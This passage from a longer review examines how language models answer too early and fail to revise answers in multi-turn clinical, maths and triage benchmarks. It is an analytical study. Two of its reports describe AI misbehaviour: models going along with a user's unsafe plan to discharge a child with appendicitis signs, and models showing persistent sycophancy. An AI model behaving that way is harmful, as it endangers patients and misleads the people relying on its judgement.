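Laboratory results probably prompt models to answer, but this did no visible harm to GPT-5-mini's accuracy. Its first answers were right in 76.8 percent of cases with early results, 77.6 percent with results in the middle and 77.1 percent with late ones. Fang and colleagues write that saving such evidence for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. That number matches the gap between Claude's first-answer accuracy and its accuracy when the question comes last, both with late results, so it doesn't measure the effect of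 moving the results.

### Why good recovery in MINT doesn't rule out anchoring

MINT's later shards add information missing from the earlier ones. A wrong first answer is mostly a guess from too little information, with no user arguing for it. Nobody put a wrong diagnosis in the first message, as the doctor did with "heart failure flare", or wrote the later findings to contradict one. GPT-5-mini's 85 percent shows that it can replace its own guess, but not how it would treat a colleague's confident label.

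The format also makes revision easy. The model gives only an action, an answer and a confidence score, with no explanation, and it can change its answer at every turn. In an ordinary chat, it would have written several paragraphs supporting the first diagnosis, perhaps with a treatment plan, and nobody would keep asking whether its answer had changed.

Models recovered much less often in a test that made them ask for the evidence. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models could request one item of evidence at a time before giving a diagnosis. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, the models had fully corrected 34.4 percent by the third round. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight, and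 Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14.

The share of available information that the models obtained also fell, from about 57 percent in each of the first two rounds to 26 percent in the last, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. MINT can't detect this aspect of premature closure, because the model receives every shard whether or not it requests it.

Still, the 34.4 percent overstates how strongly the models held to their first diagnoses. Braitsch and colleagues counted partly right diagnoses as wrong, and the third round required a precise subtype where the first had accepted a broader diagnosis. About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round also fell short by the third, mostly because the model named the right disease without the right subtype. A model could therefore update sensibly throughout and still be counted as failing to recover.

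### When there is enough evidence to answer

MINT doesn't mark the point at which a case contains enough information for a diagnosis, so it can't separate a hasty answer from a quick but justified one. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) marks this point. It uses 1,050 published case reports, each with ten candidate diagnoses and about 26 pieces of evidence. Three models independently identified the first piece that, together with the earlier ones, ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. The benchmark keeps only the cases on which all three agreed, and the deciding piece is on average about the 21st. The tested model can't change its first answer, so the benchmark measures when it commits to a diagnosis but not whether it would later correct a wrong one.

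Among the nine models tested, Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1 percent of cases, Qwen3.8-27B in 36.6 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6 percent and Kimi K2.6 in 17.0 percent. Seven of the nine were also tested with thinking mode on, which lets a model reason before each decision. In that mode, all seven answered too early in at least 94 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Perhaps a model that reasons at length about a few findings is more likely to settle on a diagnosis.

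Ruling out every alternative is a strict standard, and a doctor who is 95 percent sure may reasonably answer sooner. But early answers in this test were often wrong. When Feng and colleagues blocked every answer before the marked point and let the model continue, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could often get the diagnosis right when they answered after seeing more of the evidence.

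Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem. It never answered in 59.8 percent of cases and answered too early in only 11.3 percent, and it was right in just 34.2 percent overall. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Kimi K2.6's rate of answering too early differed between the paper's two comparisons. It was 17.0 percent in the first and 49.6 percent in the second, which is also the source of the Opus figures.

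### Why models commit so soon

Models seem to detect that something is missing but underestimate how much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models logic problems with a known number of missing facts and asked how many they needed. The models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6 percent of the time. With two facts missing, though, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. When they could ask for facts one at a time, they often stopped before they had enough. This would explain why telling a model to wait until it has enough information doesn't work very well, because the model may mistakenly report that it has enough.

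Training may encourage models to answer early. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while replying "I need the BNP first" earns nothing.

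*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) studied models that read images as well as text. It attributes their early answers to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, because that stage rewards a helpful answer at every turn. In the study, 62 percent of first answers came in the first two fifths of the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the count of early answers can't confirm it, because the study's prompt asked for either an answer or one clarifying question at every turn, which also pushes models to answer early.

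### Answering when no option is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested more directly how willing models are to commit to an answer. They took questions from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a set drawn from African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half of them. The instructions allowed the model to abstain. On the altered questions, choosing any of the remaining wrong options counted as a "false action". They also collected free-text replies to 861 health questions and to 191 queries that physicians had written to lure models into giving unsafe advice. A language model judged whether each reply committed to an answer when it should have asked a question, hedged, escalated or refused.

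Each model answered the questions with a plain prompt and with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the free-text questions, it told the model to send urgent cases for immediate care and to admit when it lacked information. The table shows how often each model committed inappropriately, first with the plain prompt and then with the safety prompt.

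| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 81% → 65% | 64% → 42% | 55% → 48% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 82% → 66% | 68% → 47% | 53% → 45% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% |
| Health questions | 25% → 19% | 21% → 16% | 34% → 28% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 74% → 54% | 77% → 62% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% |

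The safety prompt improved every model's results on every test but didn't fully fix the problem in any of them. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, but it also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a correct option, where the other four models lost only about one point. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial queries, so a tendency to commit too soon doesn't seem to be a single trait that one test can measure.

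In the health questions, the danger lies in missing information, which the models react to much less reliably than to alarming words. When a question lacked important context but mentioned nothing alarming, the models answered without asking for more in 73 to 96 percent of cases. When it lacked context and hinted at an emergency, they failed to escalate in only 5 to 36 percent. Even alarming findings didn't always stop a model from going along with a user's plan. One adversarial query described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

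The term "premature closure" doesn't fit the exam results well. The exam cases are complete, and no further finding would make a wrong option right, so the results measure a preference for a wrong answer over no answer. The free-text questions are closer to the clinical meaning. In neither kind of test does the model receive new evidence after it has answered, so Handler and colleagues measure whether a model commits to an answer, not whether it fails to revise one. A model could do badly on all four tests and still drop the heart failure diagnosis as soon as it saw the normal BNP result.

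## How an earlier answer persists through a conversation

GPT-5-mini corrected 85 percent of its wrong first answers in MINT, but models recover much less well from a wrong first reply that is a worked solution or a program rather than a choice from a list.

### A snowball problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models can do in one message and revealed them piece by piece. One of them is a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The sharded version spreads this over five messages:

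1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Three hours is a reasonable answer after the fourth message, but the model has to redo the calculation after the fifth. A model that adjusts its old answer instead might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. That ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

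A language model did most of the splitting, dividing each instruction into segments and rewriting them as things a user might say. Laban and colleagues then tested whether models could still do the task with all the shards in one message. They dropped any instruction whose score in this test fell below 80 percent of the original instruction's score, and checked the rest by hand.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, picking whichever best fits the model's last reply. For example, a model that asks how fast Jay works will probably get the third shard next. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. It can answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and the test scores every complete answer it gives. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. Laban and colleagues read 200 conversations and judged about 98 percent of them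 valid.

In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that this scoring favours the sharded condition, because a model gets several attempts and keeps its best score. Its score therefore doesn't drop if it later abandons a correct answer. On a right-or-wrong task, a model fails only if none of its attempts is correct.

### A fall of 39 percent

The main experiment tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on about 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Running each instruction ten times in each condition produced more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average score across models, out of 100.

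| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

On average, models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when all the shards came in one message, but only 61 percent when the shards came one per turn. Splitting and rewording the instructions therefore explain little of the loss.

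Stronger models did not keep a noticeably larger share of their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5 percent of its score and GPT-4.1 kept 61.8 percent, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5 percent. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1 and 60.8 percent.

Multiple turns alone don't cause the problem. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents into English, with two new sentences per turn, and neither model did worse than when given the whole document at once. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The drop in performance seems to depend on whether the model has to redo earlier work.

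The conference version won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, according to *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's page for the study's code. That version's main results still cover the original 15 models. Laban's team has also retested newer models, according to a news report, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average fall had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as relative to the shards in one message, while the 39 percent is relative to the original instruction. Measured against the shards in one message, the original fall would have been about 36 percent.

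Other results for newer models are worse. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the four right-or-wrong tasks and put the shards in a logical order, so that a confusing order couldn't explain the errors. GPT-5.2's average fell from 91 to 48.5 percent, a larger relative fall than the older GPT-4o-mini's (from 87 to 54). On Python alone, GPT-5.2 fell from 83 to 39 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the retest. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode fell from 95 to 61 percent on average. Both the retest and these results date from February 2026.

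### Able but unreliable

A model whose success rate falls from 90 to 60 percent might now solve six problems in ten every time and the other four never, or it might solve each of nine in ten on about two of every three attempts. Laban and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing repeated runs of the same instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the best run out of ten, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the gap between the best and worst runs.

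Aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent from the original instruction to the sharded conversation, where the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Most of the models could still do the task in conversation, but they often failed.

The rise in unreliability comes partly from how it is measured. On a right-or-wrong task every run scores either 0 or 100, so an instruction that a model solves in five runs out of ten gets the maximum unreliability. When an average drops from nearly perfect to 60, unreliability has to rise unless the failures all fall on the same few instructions, and here they were spread more widely. If the early messages pushed a model towards the same mistake every time, its best run would suffer too. The outcome seems instead to depend on what the model happens to assume in its first replies.

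Results with less randomness fit this explanation. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points when it got the original instruction, but still 29.7 points in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and Laban and colleagues think that a one-word difference in an early turn can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

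Splitting an instruction across two messages is enough to lower a model's scores. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions, each divided into eight pieces called shards, and merged the shards into fewer, larger messages. GPT-4o's 10th percentile score was 81 with everything in one message, 38 with two messages and 19 with eight. Its 90th percentile score fell less, from 100 with one message to 87 with two and 90 with eight. These instructions were unusually complex, so splitting a simpler one in two might lower scores less.

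### What happens to the early answer

In one recorded conversation, Llama 3.1 8B keeps an early assumption to the end. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates the calories in each. The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as "Type E", and a turn later adds 300 mini blueberry muffins as "Type F". When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model recalculates the calories in the invented croissant. By the end it has worked out the correct totals for the rolls (40,000) and the muffins (45,000), but it answers 45,000 instead of 85,000.

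The model used every fact it received, but it never removed the details it had invented, and it lost track of the question while updating them.

Laban and colleagues found signs of the same thing on a larger scale, in a pattern they call answer bloat. On three of the four tasks where they measured length, the first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as a single-message answer, but later attempts grew, and final attempts were 20 to 300 percent longer. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the model received the original instruction. The extra code is probably left over from earlier assumptions, although Laban and colleagues measured only length, not where each line came from.

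Longer replies also went with lower scores. Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the average length of the model's replies, which prevents difficult tasks from distorting the comparison. The shortest fifth averaged 40.7 points and the longest fifth 35.6. The exception was tool calls, where the shortest replies scored worst. Longer replies may contain more assumptions, but a model that is already confused may also write more.

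The timing of the first attempt is much more strongly associated with the result. Only the Python and maths tasks allow this analysis, because models usually attempted an answer on the first turn in the other four tasks.

| When the model first attempted an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
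| Last fifth | 64.4 |

Laban and colleagues write that every model scored higher when it first attempted an answer later in the conversation. Their figures include some exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth of the conversation and 50.2 when it first answered in the last fifth. The average trend is clear, and they attribute it to wrong assumptions in premature solutions, which conflict with what the user says later.

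Stopping each conversation at the first correct answer may exaggerate the trend. If "last fifth" refers to the turns that took place, every correct first attempt falls in that group, even one on the second turn. The earlier groups would then contain only conversations that began with a wrong attempt, which would lower their scores. In that case the 30.9 would be more useful as a recovery rate, meaning that models eventually solved about three in ten of the tasks on which they had made a very early mistake.

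### Contextual inertia

A premature answer does harm mainly because the model keeps it after more information arrives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that the real problem is this tendency to keep following earlier reasoning, and they study it in two kinds of conversation.

In the first kind, the user adds missing facts, as in the snowball problem. In the second, the user's first message is complete but contains wrong values, and later messages correct them. For example, the user might first say that Jay makes 28 snowballs an hour, which gives an answer of three hours, and later say that the right number is 20. A model can avoid trouble with missing facts by waiting or asking questions, but it has no reason to do either when the first message seems complete and correct.

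The heart failure example falls between the two. The normal BNP result counts against the doctor's label, so it does more than fill in a missing detail. But the doctor never says the label was wrong, so the model has to infer this.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how closely each final reply resembled the previous one in logical structure and steps. It rated most pairs as strongly similar. The ratings had nearly the same distribution whether the conversation ended with a correct or a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad.

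The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it groups conversations by whether the final answer was right, without accounting for whether the previous reply was right. High similarity isn't a fault in itself either, since a correct answer to the last snowball message reuses most of the earlier working, changing 60 ÷ 20 to 60 ÷ 12.

They also looked at where errors came from. They selected problems that the model solved more than 70 percent of the time in a single message, collected conversations in which it failed, and had GPT-4o choose one of three causes:

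- An earlier reply was wrong, and the model carried the error forward.
- An earlier reply looked correct but was misleading once new information arrived.
- The earlier replies were sound, and the model made a fresh mistake in the last turn.

GPT-4o traced 70 to 90 percent of the failures to earlier replies, meaning one of the first two causes.

That range probably overstates the role of inertia. A reply based on missing or incorrect facts will nearly always contain something wrong, so a judge who looks for an earlier error will usually find one, whether or not it caused the final mistake. Reviewers of diagnostic errors have a similar problem when they already know the true diagnosis. A stronger test would delete or replace the earlier reply and see whether the final error disappeared. (Chen and colleagues also train models to resist the tendency, using their single-message answers as a guide.)

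### Agents that repeat their own past actions

An earlier answer may persist because models treat their own replies as examples to imitate. Language models are good at continuing a pattern after seeing a few instances of it. This is useful when a person has chosen the instances, but it can also lead a model to repeat its own mistakes.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for this in agents, models that act in a series of steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. When an agent wrote the tenth word of a new reply, it gave unusually high weight to words near the tenth position in its earlier replies, and the same was true at other positions. As the history grew, the agent's attention to its own replies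 rose steadily, while its attention to messages from its environment stayed about level. Both accumulate at every step, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the difference.

Attention weights can't show that copying made the agents fail. Wan and colleagues got more direct evidence by running three models on eight tasks, including a maze, a crafting game and the number puzzle 2048, with either the full history or only the last six rounds.

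| Model | Average score, full history | Average score, last six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 |

Qwen3-8B's largest gain was in the maze, where its score rose from 39 to 74. But GPT-4o-mini did worse with less history on two of the eight tasks, probably because it lost information it needed.

The gains suggest that attention to the most recent reply isn't the whole explanation, because the shortened history still contains that reply. A long run of similar replies may do more harm than any one of them. But shortening the history also removes the environment's messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's own words from that of a long input in general. Wan and colleagues also tested a training method that reduced the position-by-position attention and raised scores slightly, which is consistent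 with copying being part of the cause.

Models do use information that arrives late. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations went to the newest documents, 13 percent to those from the first turn, and 8 percent each to those from the second and third.

### Internal states that carry over

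Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, propose that a model's internal state can trap it in a behaviour it has begun. Their framework, History-Echoes, covers three behaviours: hallucination (which here includes any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B in conversations made of separate questions on similar topics, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested.

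They measure persistence by adding two probabilities:

T = P(present now | present before) + P(absent now | absent before)

If the previous turn makes no difference, T equals 1. The amount above 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a turn that showed it than after a turn that didn't. The table shows those two probabilities, averaged over the three models.

| Behaviour and questions | After a turn with it | After a turn without it | Difference |
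|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 59 points |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 57 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 55% | 23% | 32 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 14 points |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 12 points |

Simhi and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behave in largely the same way.

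Much of this persistence could arise without any influence from the conversation. The researchers put similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one dangerous request would probably refuse a similar one in a new chat. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, but that fits both explanations, because shuffling also separates the similar questions. Asking the same questions in separate conversations would be a better control.

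Simhi and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why a behaviour persists. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The researchers averaged the arrows for replies with and without a behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, but only 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across models and datasets, larger angles were associated with stronger persistence (a rank correlation of 0.78). They suggest that when the angle is large, the arrow has further to turn and may stop partway.

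A simpler explanation for the large angles is that refusals start differently. The measurements come from the first word of each reply, and refusals tend to open with stock phrases. If that is why the arrows point in different directions, the angle does little to explain why a model keeps refusing.

History-Echoes does little to explain anchoring, because every question in its conversations is new and the model never has an earlier answer to revise. Of the three behaviours, wrong factual answers are the closest to a persistent misdiagnosis, and they also persisted the least.

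### Do models misread what the user wants?

Liu and colleagues argue that an early answer is a sensible response to an incomplete request, and that the problem starts with the user's next message. When the user adds a fragment such as "he wants 60 in total" as a correction, the model may take it as approval of what it has said so far and build on its earlier answer. They reject the idea that models lack the ability to handle long conversations.

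The scoring of the tool-call task makes this plausible. In one example, the user wants a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the correct answer must include the calls for both. A model that has already requested the Taylor Swift songs might reasonably request only the Maroon 5 songs when the user asks for them, and would fail. This could be why two of the strongest models did so badly on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95 to 33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98 to 36, while the weaker Command-A still scored 72.

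To support their account, Liu and colleagues had a second model, the mediator, rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request before the main model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6 percent. All three models tested gained the most on tool calls, by 40 to 46 points. A tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them when needed helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5 percent, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

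The mediator's success is just as consistent with contextual inertia. One of the mediator's example rules is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's responses. The main model therefore gets a clearer request but also no longer sees its own earlier answers, and either change could explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They say that larger models can't solve the problem because information about the user's intent is missing from the conversation. That information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn of a sharded conversation the user has supplied everything, and models do nearly as well with the same shards in one message as with the original instruction. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant fall of about 60 percent across models as evidence that all models share the same assumptions about a typical user. They appear to have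 misread the earlier results, in which models kept about 60 percent of their score.

A follow-up experiment by Laban and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. At the end of each sharded conversation, they told GPT-4o that its earlier solutions were wrong, restated every shard and asked it to try again. Its average score on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the same shards in a fresh conversation. Restating the request and allowing another attempt together closed about half of the gap. Misreading the user can't easily explain the other half, because by then GPT-4o had the full request and had been told that its earlier answers were wrong. The remaining difference from a fresh conversation was that its input still contained the old exchange, including those answers.

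## Noticing later evidence without using it

A model can misjudge late evidence even when the transcript contains no earlier answer to copy. It may report a finding accurately, and even explain what the finding usually means, but still reach the same conclusion as it would have without the finding. In the heart failure example, a model doing this would list the normal BNP among the results and then recommend more diuretics.

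### Six models at the triage desk

Triage nurses talk to patients arriving at an emergency department and decide how urgently each one needs care. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this task. The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (needs no tests, scans or procedures).

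Real triage conversations are confidential, so language models wrote 425 conversations based on real hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. A typical conversation has about 20 turns. The first four contain the patient's reason for coming in, called the chief complaint, and the rest cover the history, vital signs and other symptoms. Each model assigned a triage level after the first four turns and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns. It also assigned a level to each of the 425 original records, which set out the case in labelled fields.

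Srirag and colleagues score the answers by quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's errors with those it would make by handing out the same mix of levels at random:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients whose correct level is i and whom the model assigns to level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the difference between levels is squared, confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing it with level 2. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and a model that put every patient in level 3 would score 0.

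Using too little of the scale can also lower a model's kappa substantially. If the five levels were equally common, and a model put everyone from levels 1 and 2 into level 2 and everyone else into level 3, it would never rank a less urgent patient above a more urgent one, but its kappa would be only 0.5. All six models assigned mostly levels 2 and 3.

| Model | Full record | Simulated, first four turns | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, first four turns | Clinician-written, whole conversation |
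|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

On the simulated conversations, no model clearly improved over about 16 further turns, and both Qwen models got worse by more than chance would explain. On the clinician-written conversations, no change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out sizeable changes. The paper's charts for this set cover 40 conversations, not 50. These results are for models with extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on didn't remove the plateau, and neither did two other prompting strategies. In MINT, by contrast, several models corrected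 most of their wrong first answers as the case unfolded.

In another experiment, the models could choose at each checkpoint whether to commit to a level or wait for more. On the simulated set, they had committed by the halfway point in 68 to 89 percent of conversations. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of these conversations and tended to wait longer. They scored 0.929, 0.943 and 0.887, while the best model on the same 50, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295 and the two smallest scored about 0.01. (The paper's abstract gives the clinicians' range as 0.887 to 0.929, which leaves out the highest score.)

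The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contain enough information to find the right level. The three clinicians were a nurse with one year in emergency care and two doctors with two years and three months, so great expertise wasn't necessary. Answering too early doesn't explain the gap, because models that had to answer at every checkpoint did no better at the end than at the start. It is less clear why the models' scores here are lower than those in the table. The 50 conversations may have been unusually hard for them, or the option of waiting may have made their answers worse. The scores from models that had to answer at every checkpoint cover only the full set of conversations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

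### Is the opening complaint an anchor?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. They tested this by shuffling the turns in simulated conversations, deleting the four opening turns, moving those turns to the end, or deleting stretches of the later conversation. At the first checkpoint, deleting the opening turns, which contain the complaint, lowered kappa by 0.03 to 0.21, and shuffling lowered it by 0.09 to 0.25. Deleting later stretches made little difference at any checkpoint.

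By the end of the conversation, however, most of the drop in kappa had disappeared. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered kappa when the models had all the remaining text. An asterisk marks a change whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Turns shuffled | Complaint deleted | Complaint moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.019 | −0.018 |
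| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.022 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.001 | −0.010 | +0.013 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.016 | −0.089* | −0.034 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.016 | −0.040* | −0.020 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | +0.018 | −0.062* | −0.026 |

A model that relied only on the complaint should have lost nearly all its score without it. Gemma-4-31B lost almost nothing, and even Gemma-4-E4B, which lost the most, kept about three quarters of its score.

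The later turns probably repeat much of what the chief complaint contains, since all six models could use those turns alone to write a complaint fairly similar in meaning to the real one. This repetition would explain why deleting a later stretch made so little difference. If a patient mentions chest pain four times, deleting one mention removes little information, so the small effect doesn't prove that the models ignored the stretch when it was present.

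Moving the complaint to the end is the most informative test, and it restored every model's original score to within the margin of error. A complaint that comes last can't be an early framing. If the models give it too much weight, the cause is more likely to be its content than its position. (Kappa summarises the whole set, so equal scores could still hide different answers for individual patients.)

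Contextual inertia and commitment effects cannot explain the plateau, because each checkpoint is a fresh prompt containing the transcript so far. The models never see a level that they assigned earlier, so they have no answer of their own to repeat or defend.

At the last checkpoint, the model receives the whole conversation in one prompt, so this is effectively a single-turn baseline. The gap between that score and the score on full records therefore can't come from evidence arriving gradually. Format is a more likely cause, since a record has a labelled field for each vital sign and a conversation scatters them through the dialogue. The simulated dialogues may also have oddities that confuse models but not clinicians. On the clinician-written conversations, some models did at least as well as on the records. Gemma-4-E4B reached 0.69 at the second checkpoint, compared with 0.61 on the records,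 which contradicts the paper's claim that every model does worse at every checkpoint on both sets. The patients in the two sets differ, so this comparison is only rough.

### Red flags and growing confidence

To check whether models notice the later evidence at all, Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list the red flags (warning signs) in everything after the opening complaint, then counted those that both models found. In the simulated conversations, the most urgent patients had 3.8 red flags on average and the least urgent had 1.8. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8. So the two models can find relevant evidence after the opening complaint.

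The next step was to see whether this evidence moves a model towards the right level. The measure is surprisal, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability:

S = −ln p(correct level)

Surprisal here is measured in nats. It is 0 when the model is certain of the correct level, 0.69 when the model gives that level a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 when the probability is 1 percent.

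On the simulated conversations, the average surprisal of the correct level rose at every checkpoint for all four open-weight models. The total rise was smallest for Qwen-3.5-9B, at 0.74 nats (2.22 to 2.96), and largest for Gemma-4-31B, at 1.82 nats (8.45 to 10.27). In a typical case, the probability of the correct level fell to about half its starting value for Qwen-3.5-9B and about a sixth for Gemma-4-31B. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three models and fell for Gemma-4-E4B, from 4.64 to 4.04 nats.

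Srirag and colleagues read this as a failure to integrate evidence, in which models extract the right information and then move away from the truth. The starting values suggest a slightly different reading. A model with no information that gave each level 20 percent would have a surprisal of 1.61, and all four models were worse than that after four turns. Gemma-4-31B had the highest surprisal of the four but also the best kappa. Confident wrong answers dominate average surprisal, which can rise without any answer changing. If a model is wrong about 60 patients in 100, and gives the correct level 5 percent in those cases and 95 percent in the others, its average surprisal is 1.82. If it later becomes more certain of every answer, and those figures move to 1 and 99 percent, the average rises to 2.77.

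The models seem to become more certain as the conversation gets longer without becoming more accurate. That is still a failure to use evidence properly, because a well-calibrated reasoner's average surprisal shouldn't rise as information comes in. It resembles the information distortion that Kostopoulou and colleagues measured in doctors, who grew more confident in their leading diagnosis after reading neutral findings, but confirming that the models do the same would require their ratings of individual findings. The evidence for noticing comes from Claude and GPT, which listed the red flags, while the evidence for not using comes from surprisal figures for Gemma and Qwen. And a model that finds red flags when given six categories to fill in may not notice them while choosing a triage level.

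### A booking assistant that stops learning

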